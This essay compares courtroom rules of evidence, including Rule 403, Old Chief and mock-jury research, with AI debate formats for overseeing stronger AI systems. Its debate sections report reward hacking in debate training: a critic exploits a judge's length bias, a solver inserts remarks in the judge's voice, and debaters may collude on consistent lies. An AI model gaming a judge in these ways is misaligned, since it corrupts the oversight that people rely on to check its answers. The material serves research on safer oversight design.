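# Courtroom Rules of Evidence and Advocacy as Models for AI Debate Formats

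## AI debate and the division of work in a trial

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the better-supported answer. Courts settle disputes of fact in much the same way. Lawyers for each side argue before a jury that starts out knowing almost nothing about the matter, and the law of evidence limits what the lawyers may show, ask and say. Many of these limits exist because juries can make mistakes, which is also the main worry about judges in AI debate. Because the word "judge" refers to different jobs in the two fields, "debate judge" here means the person or model that decides an AI debate, and "trial judge" means the official who presides in court.

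### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debate judge reads the whole exchange and decides which system won. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing". One system's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each towards whatever raises its chance of winning. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer, in the hope that training against a capable opponent has taught the system to open with an answer that survives attack.

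"AI Safety via Debate" first gives the example of a traveller deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller has heard only a small fraction of the possible arguments about either place. But if Alice had a better reply, she would use it, so one line of argument between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments.

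The formal version replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its work stays manageable as questions get longer. On its own, H can answer only easy questions q (the class P). If one system, Alice, supplies an answer x for H to check, the method can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent then attacks x with a reply y, Alice wins when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening of hers survives every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

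Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute too large for it to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose until they disagree about a single number, which the judge, H, can test.

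People are not polynomial-time algorithms, so with human judges the scheme depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit, one arguing for the true label and one for a false label, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose misleading ones. From six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate in which the liar had to declare its label at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the classifier then had only two labels to choose from instead of ten. When it could still pick any of the ten, and every mistake counted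 as a win for the liar, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

### Why winning can reward persuasion

The reward in this game depends on the debate judge's decision, whether or not that decision is correct. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a version in which the reward also depends on the debate judge's confidence. If the debate judge is 75% sure of answer A, the system arguing for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent gets a small negative one. The speaker calls the debaters "essentially trained to win".

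Irving and colleagues noted that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a system that opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. They admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible resembles training it to deceive. They also considered rewarding both systems for honesty but rejected the idea, because without a prior definition of honesty the two could collude on lies that fit together. The remaining safeguard is the opponent, whose refutation helps only if it persuades the judge. The forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares debate to a market, which efficiently supplies mistaken consumers with the wrong goods. Skilled debaters facing a biased judge will likewise exploit any gap between what is true and what is persuasive. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau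 and colleagues (2025) outlined how a developer might argue that a system is safe because it was trained through debate, but they had to assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one language model in two roles, a solver who answers a mathematics problem and a critic who attacks the answer, with a weaker model as debate judge. They used the true answers only to measure the judge's accuracy. In early runs the critic's replies grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for any excess. Under the cap, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than in a comparison run without a critic. In the comparison run,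 the solver learned to write remarks into its solutions in the voice of the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so nearly every time.

Training rewarded only winning, so it produced the same nitpicking critic whether the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against the solver. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge by default unless designers restrict the players. They limited the critic to 150 words, which is sometimes too few to explain a subtle error.

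As of 2026, that experiment provides the first evidence that debate training reduces this kind of exploitation, but nobody has yet shown that the benefit carries over to questions without checkable answers, which most need a method like debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but gave weaker AI judges no comparable gain in most settings.

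### One item of evidence in a jury trial

In a jury trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact, according to the U.S. Courts' *Handbook for Trial Jurors*. Lawyers call whoever decides the facts the fact-finder. This is usually the jury, but sometimes a judge sits without one and decides both the law and the facts.

In an invented case, a delivery van hits a cyclist, and she sues the company, claiming that the driver was careless and that the company should never have let him keep driving. While the depot manager is on the witness stand, her lawyer asks him to identify a company file that records two earlier collisions by the driver, then offers the file in evidence.

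The company's lawyer has to object promptly and give a reason. Here, the lawyer argues that jurors will conclude that a man who crashed twice before was careless again, and the federal rules generally forbid using a person's character to prove how he acted on one occasion. The cyclist's lawyer answers that she is offering the file for a different purpose, to show what the company knew. The lawyers argue this point at the judge's bench or before the trial starts, so that the jurors do not hear about evidence the judge may exclude.

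The trial judge then decides whether the jury may see the file, not whether the driver was careless. In doing so, the trial judge may weigh the file's value as proof against the risk that jurors will misuse it. If the trial judge sustains the objection, the file stays out and neither lawyer may mention it. If a question or answer has already revealed the collisions, the trial judge gives an instruction to disregard, which tells the jurors to ignore what they heard. If the trial judge overrules the objection, the file becomes part of the record, the body of admitted evidence on which argument and verdict must rest. The trial judge may also give a limiting instruction that the jurors may use the file to decide what the company knew but not how the driver drove that day.

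In closing argument, the cyclist's lawyer can tell the jurors what the file implies about the company, but she cannot add a third collision that no witness or document mentioned. U.S. Courts jury instructions from the Southern District of Texas define evidence as testimony, exhibits, facts the lawyers agree on and facts the court directs the jury to find. They expressly exclude the lawyers' statements, arguments and questions. Under the same instructions, jurors should not let an objection, or the ruling on it, influence them. The trial judge explains the law, including who has to prove what, and the jurors then withdraw to decide.

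The 2018 debate game gives nearly all of this work to the debate judge. Bob can complain that a statement of Alice's is misleading, and Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge should punish a system whose opponent exposes it in this way. But the judge has already read the statement by the time Bob complains, and nobody in the game can keep it from the judge in the way a trial judge can keep evidence from a jury.

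### O'Keefe's proposal

Irving and colleagues considered legal argument a useful analogy for debate because lawyers and expert witnesses also explain difficult matters to people without training in them. One large difference they noted is that a lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas debaters in their design choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters often remove this choice. In the digit experiment, one side had to defend a falsehood, and Carro and colleagues assigned one debater the true statement and the other the false one.

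Cullen O'Keefe, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, took the comparison further in a short post of 20 July 2020, *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*. He pointed out that trials are among the few settings where the stakes are high, argument is tightly restricted, and truth is the stated aim. Parliamentary and election debates also have high stakes, but they restrict speakers less and are more prone to political theatre.

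The post describes how the Federal Rules of Evidence, the code for US federal courts, restrict argument. Evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless a rule excludes it. Most of the code consists of exceptions, many of which exist because fact-finders make mistakes. Some are specific, such as the ban on using a witness's religious beliefs to attack their credibility. Others are loose standards, most importantly Rule 403, which lets a court exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof.

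O'Keefe saw two uses for such rules. Developers could train AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could screen out arguments that break the rules before the debate judge sees them. The post does not choose between the two. With training, someone has to detect violations while the debaters learn, and afterwards the developer relies on them to keep following the rules. A mediator has to detect violations in every debate, but protects the debate judge whatever the debaters have learned. A word limit suits both uses because a program can count words, but Rule 403 fits neither use very well. Whoever applies it must estimate how much an item ought to sway a rational reader, which is close to the question the debate judge needed help with in the first place.

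The post justifies imitating the rules by appealing to the courts' long experience, and cites no study of whether the rules improve verdicts. That experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because courts seldom find out whether a verdict was true. Mock-jury experiments, in which volunteers decide a simulated case and researchers randomly vary the evidence or instructions, can at least measure how those changes affect the verdict. A comment on the post, drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, called the idea "eminently sensible" but expressed doubt that all rules made for questions of guilt would generalise.

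### Four kinds of restriction

The collision file met restrictions of four different kinds on its way to the jury, and each has a possible counterpart in AI debate.

Courts control what the fact-finder sees, and an AI debate can similarly control which passages, data or images reach the debate judge. Accuracy is not a sufficient test for admission. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it, so a debate may reach the right verdict and still leave the debate judge with an interpretation that a debater chose for strategic reasons. Excluding evidence can also hurt the honest side. In the digit experiment, the players could reveal only the lit pixels, and the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the restriction, since an honest player could have disproved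 an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

Courts also control how lawyers question witnesses. The cyclist's lawyer normally may not ask a friendly witness a question that suggests its own answer, but the company's lawyer may do so when cross-examining the same witness. AI debates rarely have witnesses, but one system can question another. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a form of cross-examination they were working with at OpenAI in 2019.

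Restrictions can also apply to what advocates say in argument, as with the lawyer who cannot mention a third collision and the critic who has only 150 words. Some debate experiments let debaters quote a source text in a form that the debate judge can trust. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* wants debaters to support factual claims with papers or with code that a person can run, and says this is why the game does not descend into debaters making things up.

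Finally, the trial judge tells the jury who bears the burden of proof, what counts as evidence, and which inferences from the file to avoid. Unlike excluding evidence, these instructions work only if the jurors, whose judgement is in doubt, follow them. Debate theorists already treat such instructions as part of the design. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments.

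How a debate judge treats advocacy seems to matter a good deal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems and asked the weaker model to judge whether the stronger one's answer was correct. In three of five pairings, adding a critic improved the weaker model's score at telling right answers from wrong by 7 to 16 percentage points over a format in which only the answer's author spoke. In those pairings, the critic was better than the weaker model at classifying answers, and the weaker model checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at classifying answers, and the weaker model checked far less once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Because the critic's advantage and the checking were absent in the same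 pairings, we can't tell from these results which of them explains the difference. But in those two pairings the weaker model took what an advocate said as evidence, a mistake the Texas instructions warn jurors against.

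## Excluding relevant evidence that misleads more than it informs

A trial judge can exclude evidence even when it is relevant, so the company's lawyer in the cycling case did not have to claim that the driver's two earlier collisions were irrelevant. *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, gives federal courts one test for deciding whether evidence is relevant and another for deciding whether to exclude it anyway.

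### The tests of relevance and exclusion

Rule 401 sets a low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is "of consequence in determining the action". The drafters quoted a textbook's remark in their notes that "A brick is not a wall", meaning that an item can be relevant without proving anything on its own.

Under the second element, relevance depends on what the parties are trying to prove. The collision file would be irrelevant if the only open question were the cost of the cyclist's treatment. The fact doesn't have to be in dispute. Courts routinely admit charts and other background material that nobody contests. Relevance can also depend on another fact. For example, a spoken warning shows that someone knew of a danger only if that person heard it.

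Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another court rule excludes it. Irrelevant evidence is not admissible.

Under Rule 403, a judge weighs an item's probative value against the dangers of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition. Probative value is how much the item should change a rational fact-finder's belief about a disputed fact. The drafters defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Evidence is not unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages a party's case, since good evidence does that too.

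Because the dangers must "substantially" outweigh the value, evidence stays in even when its dangers are slightly greater than its value. According to the drafters' notes, the trial judge should also consider whether a limiting instruction would work and whether the party could prove the point in some other way. The drafters left unfair surprise off the list of dangers because they thought giving the other side more time was a better remedy than exclusion. The equivalent in an AI debate would be an extra turn for a debater whose opponent produces a new source.

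### What overweighting does to a decision

Calculating the odds can show when exclusion helps. Suppose a fact-finder considers answers A and B equally likely, so the odds on A are one to one. The fact-finder then sees an item of evidence that is twice as likely to exist if A is true as if B is true. It should double the odds to two to one, a probability of 67%. A fact-finder who overweights the item and multiplies the odds by ten reaches ten to one, or 91%. This fact-finder is far too confident but still favours A, so the decision is the same.

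The fact-finder may also hear contrary evidence that is four times as likely to exist if B is true as if A is true. If they weigh the first item correctly, the odds on A are two to four, a 33% probability, and they should choose B. If they overweight it, the odds are ten to four, or 71%, and they wrongly choose A. If the trial judge excludes it, the odds are one to four, or 20%, and they choose B.

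| Probability of A | Item weighted correctly | Item overweighted | Item excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrary evidence | 67% | 91% | 50% |
| Contrary evidence of four to one | 33% | 71% | 20% |

Excluding an item of evidence improves the decision only when overweighting the item would reverse that decision. For this item, that happens when the rest of the evidence puts the probability of A between 9% and 33%. Below 9%, B remains more probable even after a tenfold increase in the odds of A. Between 33% and 50%, exclusion does harm, because the item should change the decision to A and without it the fact-finder chooses B. Above 50%, the fact-finder chooses A with or without the item.

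Exclusion also affects calibration, meaning how well the fact-finder's confidence matches the evidence. In both rows of the table, overweighting makes the odds five times too high, while exclusion makes them half what they should be, so exclusion leaves the fact-finder closer to the correct odds regardless of the other evidence. This is true even in the first row, where overweighting does not change the decision. More generally, if an item should multiply the odds by L and the fact-finder multiplies them by W, admitting it leaves the odds wrong by a factor of W/L and excluding it leaves them wrong by a factor of L. Exclusion gives the smaller error when W is greater than L².

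If an item of evidence should double the odds but the fact-finder would quadruple them, admitting it does as much damage as excluding it. An item that should multiply the odds by five is worth admitting even if the fact-finder would multiply them by ten, because excluding it would do more damage than the exaggeration. Similarly, under Rule 403, the more probative an item is, the greater its danger must be before a court may exclude it.

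Calibration affects decisions whenever the standard of proof is above 50%. *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding* (Lee, 2025) discusses the philosopher Larry Laudan's proposal that a criminal court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + 1/n), where n is how many times worse society considers a wrongful conviction than a wrongful acquittal. If n is ten, the threshold is 91%, the figure the overweighted item reaches in the first row. The correct figure of 67% would mean an acquittal. If an AI debate format rewarded debaters according to the judge's confidence, the same exaggeration would earn a debater extra reward even when its answer was right.

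### Old Chief and the less inflammatory substitute

A court can often exclude an item without losing what it proves, because the party could prove the same thing in a less dangerous way. The US Supreme Court decided a 1997 case on that basis.

Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight in which someone fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a violent crime, and possessing a gun after being convicted of a serious crime. His earlier conviction was for an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to admit that he had a conviction that barred him from possessing a gun, so that the jurors would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge let the jury see the full record of the conviction, and the jury found him guilty on every charge.

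Justice Souter (1997), in *Old Chief v. United States*, wrote for a 5–4 majority that the trial judge should have kept the record out. Old Chief's offer did not make the record irrelevant, since Rule 401 sets a low bar that doesn't depend on other proof, but it did affect the record's probative value under Rule 403. A trial judge should compare an item of evidence with the available substitutes. If one of them proves about as much with less danger, the judge should discount the value of the original before weighing it. Souter rejected treating each item as "an island" and weighing only its own value and danger, because a party could then choose the most prejudicial of several equally good proofs, knowing that a milder one would still be available if the court excluded it.

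Once the defendant has admitted the conviction, the record barely changes the odds, because the fact it proves is already certain. But the record can still mislead as much as it could before the admission.

Souter described two ways jurors might misuse the record. They might take the old assault as a sign that Old Chief was more likely to have committed the new one, which is the kind of overweighting shown in the table. They might also convict him as a bad man who deserved prison whether or not he was guilty this time. The table does not capture this second danger, because a juror could correctly put the probability of guilt at 33% and convict anyway. A screener who checked only whether a fact-finder's probabilities were sensible would miss it. A debate judge could make a similar mistake by awarding the win to the more courteous debater while believing the other's answer.

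The majority did not give defendants a general right to replace evidence with admissions. Prosecutors may normally choose the evidence they use to prove a case, and Souter defended that practice, writing that "a syllogism is not a story". One vivid piece of testimony can bear on several disputed facts at once. Jurors expect to see certain things, such as the gun in a gun case, and may hold their absence against the side that fails to produce them. An abrupt admission may also make jurors wonder what they aren't being told. Old Chief's conviction was an exception because it concerned his legal status, which another court had settled years earlier, and omitting the name of the offense left no gap in the account of the fight.

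Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that the exception was so clear-cut. She argued that jurors would be just as puzzled by missing information about the earlier crime as by any other gap. She also argued that showing jurors the record could hardly be unfair, since it directly proved something the prosecution had to prove.

Both opinions rest on beliefs about how jurors think. In *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda*, the legal scholar Richard Lempert (2001) takes the majority's picture of jurors as a subject for research and examines the agenda for empirical jury studies that follows from the case.

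Comparing evidence with its substitutes should be easier in an AI debate than in court, because a language model can produce a plainer version of a passage in seconds. A screener could ask a debater to state a finding without the distressing anecdote around it. But Souter's defence of the full story suggests a limit to such substitution. If a debater could force its opponent to replace any item of evidence with a bare concession, it could concede the steps of a good argument one by one and leave the debate judge with a list of admitted facts and no sense of how they fit together.

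### The case for admitting everything

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that courts should never exclude evidence to protect the fact-finder. *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827) argues that only the delay and expense of obtaining an item can justify leaving it out, and only if they are likely to outweigh its value. His collected writings on evidence in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843) add that vexation, meaning trouble to the people involved, may also justify exclusion depending on the circumstances, but that avoiding deception never can. Bentham preferred to handle suspicious evidence with safeguards such as a code of instructions on how to weigh it.

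Lawyers call this position free proof. Lee explains that Bentham was reacting against older European rules that fixed the weight of evidence in advance, so that two unimpeachable eyewitnesses counted as full proof and circumstantial evidence counted for little. He wanted fact-finders to reason about each case instead. Laudan revived the idea in 2006 and added that any rule excluding relevant evidence should be shown to reduce wrong verdicts. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška disagreed with both. He saw the rules as a way to discipline people whose reasoning has limits. Lee sides with him, arguing that unrestricted evidence can make decisions less accurate. Lee bases that claim on general research on bias in human judgement, but Laudan's demand for proof that a particular rule works is still fair.

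The 2018 debate game is a free-proof system in Bentham's sense, with the opponent's reply as the only remedy for a misleading statement. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out conditions under which such a system reveals enough. In their model, the parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present. If there is only one party, and the decision-maker knows what it wants and what sort of information it has, the decision-maker can assume the worst about anything missing. The party therefore does better to disclose the information, even without an opponent.

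A less sophisticated decision-maker may need to hear from opposing parties, and even that is not always enough. Competition between the parties can lead to the right answer if their interests are sufficiently opposed. If one side's omission is leading the decision-maker to the wrong answer, the other side stands to lose and so has a reason to supply the missing information. But the losing side must have that information, and the decision-maker must interpret it correctly.

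AI debate meets the condition of opposed interests by design. Whether it meets the others depends on the format. Debate is close to the model if debaters can only quote from a source that the debate judge trusts, but not if they can assert anything. The overweighting example does not meet the condition on interpretation. In its second row, the fact-finder ends up at 71% instead of 33% even though nobody has hidden anything. The opponent can argue that the item is worth only two to one, but may struggle to convince the fact-finder if the item is persuasive.

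### Two models in which exclusion improves accuracy

Economists have also built models in which a court does better by excluding relevant evidence, even though jurors make no errors in weighing the evidence they study. In the first model, from *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012), understanding evidence takes effort, and each juror chooses which items to study.

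They give the example of a juror who must decide whether a car was travelling at more than 50 miles per hour. At first, any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong answer. The juror also loses 5 points for understanding one item of evidence, which reveals whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and 35 points for understanding another, which reveals whether it was between 10 and 50. The juror's options are as follows.

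| What the juror studies | Chance of a correct decision | Juror's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 50% | −50 |
| The cheap item only | 70% | −35 |
| The costly item only | 90% | −45 |
| Both items | 100% | −40 |

When both items of evidence are available, the juror studies only the one that is easier to study and is right 70% of the time. If the trial judge excludes that item, the juror studies the harder one rather than guess, and is right 90% of the time.

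Making the easier item less informative can work even better. Suppose it shows only whether the speed was between 0 and 10. This tells the juror so little on its own that they study both items and always decide correctly. Lester and colleagues conclude that better evidence can lead to worse decisions, and that a trial judge may have good reason to exclude more evidence when the jury is more capable.

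In this model, excluding evidence cannot help if every item is more valuable alongside the others and studying one does not make the next harder to study. It can help when items substitute for one another, as a toll record and a parking ticket do if both show that a suspect was in New York. Lester and colleagues expect substitutes to be common where two opponents present rival stories. They suggest this may partly explain why excluding evidence to improve accuracy is largely confined to common-law systems, where the parties gather the evidence, and is rare in continental Europe, where a judge often gathers it.

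The model assumes that the trial judge cares only about accuracy, cannot reward the juror's effort, and knows in advance how informative each item is on average and how much effort it typically takes to examine. It also assumes that the juror draws no conclusions from what is missing. The designers of an AI debate can give a debate judge more computing time, or train it to check everything, so they may have less need to steer its attention by removing evidence. Language models may still have the same problem as the juror, however. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, some of the weaker models relied on the critic and checked less, much like the juror who skips the item that takes more effort, though the experiment cannot show whether saving effort was the reason.

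In the second model, jurors may misread a party's decision to show them something. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, imagine a man accused of robbing a shop at 10:00 p.m. He has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. Taken at face value, the video supports his innocence only mildly, because he could still have driven to the shop in time. But jurors may also ask what kind of defendant would show them such a video.

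An innocent defendant might worry that a video will look like a prepared alibi and hold it back, while a guilty one expects it to help and produces it. If the jurors believe that only an innocent man would show the video, they will move towards acquitting when they should move towards convicting. This can happen even when everyone reasons soundly, because some of their beliefs about one another are wrong. Bull and Watson conclude that a court guarding against the worst case should exclude an item when the possible inferences from the choice to show it are stronger than its face value.

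They apply the model to a Massachusetts case that resembles the cyclist's. Robitaille fell on a theatre staircase, and the trial court let her show that two girls had fallen there a few weeks earlier when the carpet was loose. An appeal court held that this was a mistake because no evidence showed that the carpet was in the same condition when she fell. In Bull and Watson's simplified version, the earlier accident can mislead the jury if the injured person's private impression of the carpet is very accurate, registering a loose carpet at least 33 times out of 36. That person's choice to rely on the earlier accident then reveals a lot, and jurors may misjudge what it reveals.

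This model has a single litigant, whereas an AI debate has two, and one might correct a false impression left by the other. The model also judges a rule by its worst possible outcome, which favours exclusion. One of its results suggests a milder remedy than exclusion. When two documents are weak separately but strong together, the court may do best to admit them only as a pair. Similarly, a screener could let a debater quote a sentence only with the passage that qualifies it.

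Neither model measures how often exclusion helps in practice. Bull and Watson also mention a US appeal court that called exclusion for unfair prejudice "a useless procedure" in trials without a jury. The trial judge has to see the item to rule on it. An AI debate would need a screener separate from the debate judge to avoid the same problem.

### What a screener would have to estimate

Suppose two AI systems debate whether the main result of a medical study is correct. The system arguing against the result truthfully points out that the lead author has retracted two earlier papers. Like the collision file, this fact is relevant under Rule 401, but a debate judge might give it so much weight that the study's data hardly matter.

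To apply Rule 403, a screener must first estimate how much weight the retractions deserve, meaning how much more common they are among researchers whose results are wrong than among those whose results are right. The screener doesn't need to know whether this study is right, just as a trial judge can rule on the collision file without knowing whether the driver was careless. But the screener may know far less about medical research than the debaters do, whereas a trial judge knows about as much about driving as anyone in the room.

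The debater's choice of evidence makes the estimate even harder. A system that searches thousands of facts about a study for the most damaging one will find something bad whether or not the result is correct. That fact should therefore count for less than if it had been found by chance. The screener can't tell how much less without knowing what else the debater looked at and left out.

The screener must also predict how much weight the debate judge will give the item. Researchers can measure this for a class of items by running debates with and without such items on questions whose answers are known. A screener that relies on its own impression may share the debate judge's bias, especially if both are similar models. If it also estimates that the retractions should multiply the odds by ten, it will not detect the overweighting and will admit them.

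A screener that doesn't know the answer will have the most trouble judging whether excluding an item would prevent a wrong decision. In the worked example, that depended on whether the rest of the evidence put the probability of A between 9% and 33%. A screener that could judge this reliably would already have most of what it needed to settle the debate. The calibration test is more practical because the screener can compare W with L² without assessing the rest of the evidence, as long as the item's weight is independent of that evidence. Souter's comparison with substitutes requires even less, because the screener only has to judge whether a milder item proves about as much.

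Even a screener with good estimates might do better to admit the evidence and tell the debate judge how much weight to give it. In the worked example, the screener could say that the retractions should only double the odds. A judge who followed this advice would reach the correct 33%, whereas exclusion would leave the judge at 20%. Exclusion is better only where such advice fails, which researchers would have to test for each judge. They can do so on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and the judge's bias may be larger or smaller on those.

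## Whether jurors overweight the evidence that courts exclude

US courts assume that jurors would misuse gruesome photographs, a defendant's criminal record, and secondhand statements from people who are not in court. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, mostly in mock-jury experiments, and found uneven support for them.

### Influence and error

Mock-jury experiments can measure how much a piece of evidence changes the conviction rate. To call that change an error, researchers would have to know how large it should be, and in a realistic case they seldom do.

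Close cases make the problem worse, as Laudan and Allen (2011) argue in *The Devastating Impact of Prior Crimes Evidence and Other Myths*. Experimenters usually write cases that could go either way, because one more piece of evidence can't change many verdicts when guilt is obvious. Suppose jurors convict when the probability of guilt passes 91%, and the other evidence puts it at 85%. A piece of evidence that should double the odds of guilt raises the probability to 92%. Even if every juror weighs it perfectly, the conviction rate goes from zero to 100%. Another eyewitness could have had the same effect without anyone calling the jurors biased.

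Some study designs let researchers detect errors in how jurors weigh evidence. If an item proves nothing, any influence it has on jurors is too much. If the researchers produced the evidence themselves, they may know how accurate it is and can compare that with the weight jurors give it. They can also check whether an item makes jurors respond less to the other evidence.

Researchers who study real trials sometimes use the judge's opinion as a stand-in for the truth. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues compared juries' verdicts with the verdicts the judges would have reached (*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, 2005). They found little sign that complicated evidence explained the disagreements, which seemed to arise mostly because judges needed less proof to convict. But judges can be wrong too, and they have often seen the evidence they kept from the jury.

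### Gruesome photographs

The federal rules have no special rule for photographs of wounds and bodies, so trial judges apply Rule 403. The fear is that disgust or anger will make jurors want to punish someone, and the defendant is the only person they can punish. Often nobody disputes the injuries, and a picture of them does little to show who caused them.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found that mock jurors convict more often after seeing gruesome photographs than after seeing neutral ones, though the effect was small.

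Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied both the photographs and the wording of the testimony. Of the mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs, 41.2% convicted, compared with 38.2% of those who saw neutral ones. Both rates were significantly higher than among those who saw no photographs. Without the neutral photographs for comparison, the increase in convictions would have seemed to come from the gore, even though ordinary photographs also had this effect.

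Jessica Salerno, a psychologist at Arizona State University, showed all her mock jurors some inoffensive photographs and added gruesome ones for some of them, either in colour or in black and white. The colour photographs increased convictions, and jurors' reports of disgust statistically accounted for the increase. The same photographs in black and white had no such effect. ASU News, in *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017), put the increase from colour at two and a half times. Both versions show the same wounds, so jurors were probably not responding to extra information.

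Salerno's second experiment, with 354 people, also varied the strength of the defence's evidence. Jurors who had seen the gruesome photographs in colour were less affected by whether that evidence was strong or weak. This is better evidence of error than a higher conviction rate, because a strong defence should help a defendant more than a weak one, whatever the right verdict is.

Printing the photographs in black and white therefore looks like a good substitute of the kind Justice Souter wanted trial judges to consider. Limiting their number looks less useful, because Bean (2020), in *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*, found that verdicts did not differ whether jurors saw one gruesome photograph or several.

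The closest equivalent in an AI debate is a vivid example that adds little information. Suppose two systems disagree about how often a drug causes liver failure. One of them describes a patient's last days in detail, although both accept that the patient died of it. The death is relevant, but its details don't show how often the drug causes liver failure.

Most AI debates are in text, and the evidence on whether gruesome descriptions sway jurors is mixed. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, gruesome testimony changed neither the jurors' emotions nor their verdicts. *The influence of gruesome evidence on juror emotion and decision making*, a thesis reporting four studies with written transcripts, suggests that verbal descriptions of injuries may make jurors more likely to convict, and that gruesome information has the most effect when the other evidence is weak. This evidence doesn't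 support a ban on vivid examples in text. If debaters can show images, the colour experiments support asking for a plainer version, which would do little harm to the honest side's case.

### Past crimes and bad character

Rule 404 generally bars evidence of a person's character, including past crimes, when a party offers it to show that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. A court may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving motive or, as with the driver's collision file, knowledge.

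Rule 609 makes a further exception for witnesses, including defendants who testify. A party may use certain past convictions to suggest that a witness is lying. The theory, which Oliver Wendell Holmes set out in 1884, is that a person who was ready to break the law is also ready to lie. All but three US states routinely allow this use of convictions, according to *Reforming Prior Conviction Impeachment* (2023), from the defence lawyers' association NACDL. Jurors may use a defendant's conviction to judge whether he is truthful, but not whether he is the sort of person who commits crimes.

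Courts limit evidence of a defendant's earlier crimes on the assumption that jurors would give it far too much weight, reasoning that he did it before, so he did it again. *The Silence Penalty* (Bellin, 2018) gives the example of Ronald Cotton, who truthfully testified that he had not committed a break-in and rape. The jury heard about his earlier convictions for breaking and entering and for assault with intent to commit rape, and convicted him. DNA evidence later cleared him. His case shows what the rules are meant to prevent, though we can't know whether the jury would have believed him if it hadn't heard about his earlier convictions.

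Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested how mock jurors use a defendant's past conviction. They approached 160 adults around Boston, in places such as laundromats and airports, and gave each a two-page account of either a car theft or a murder. The account mentioned either no record or a past conviction for the same crime, the other crime, or perjury. Everyone who read about a conviction was also instructed to use it only to judge the defendant's believability. If jurors followed that instruction, a perjury conviction should have hurt the defendant most.

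| Past conviction | Convicted, car theft case | Convicted, murder case | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 35% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Same crime | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| The other crime | 70% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 70% | 50% | 60% |

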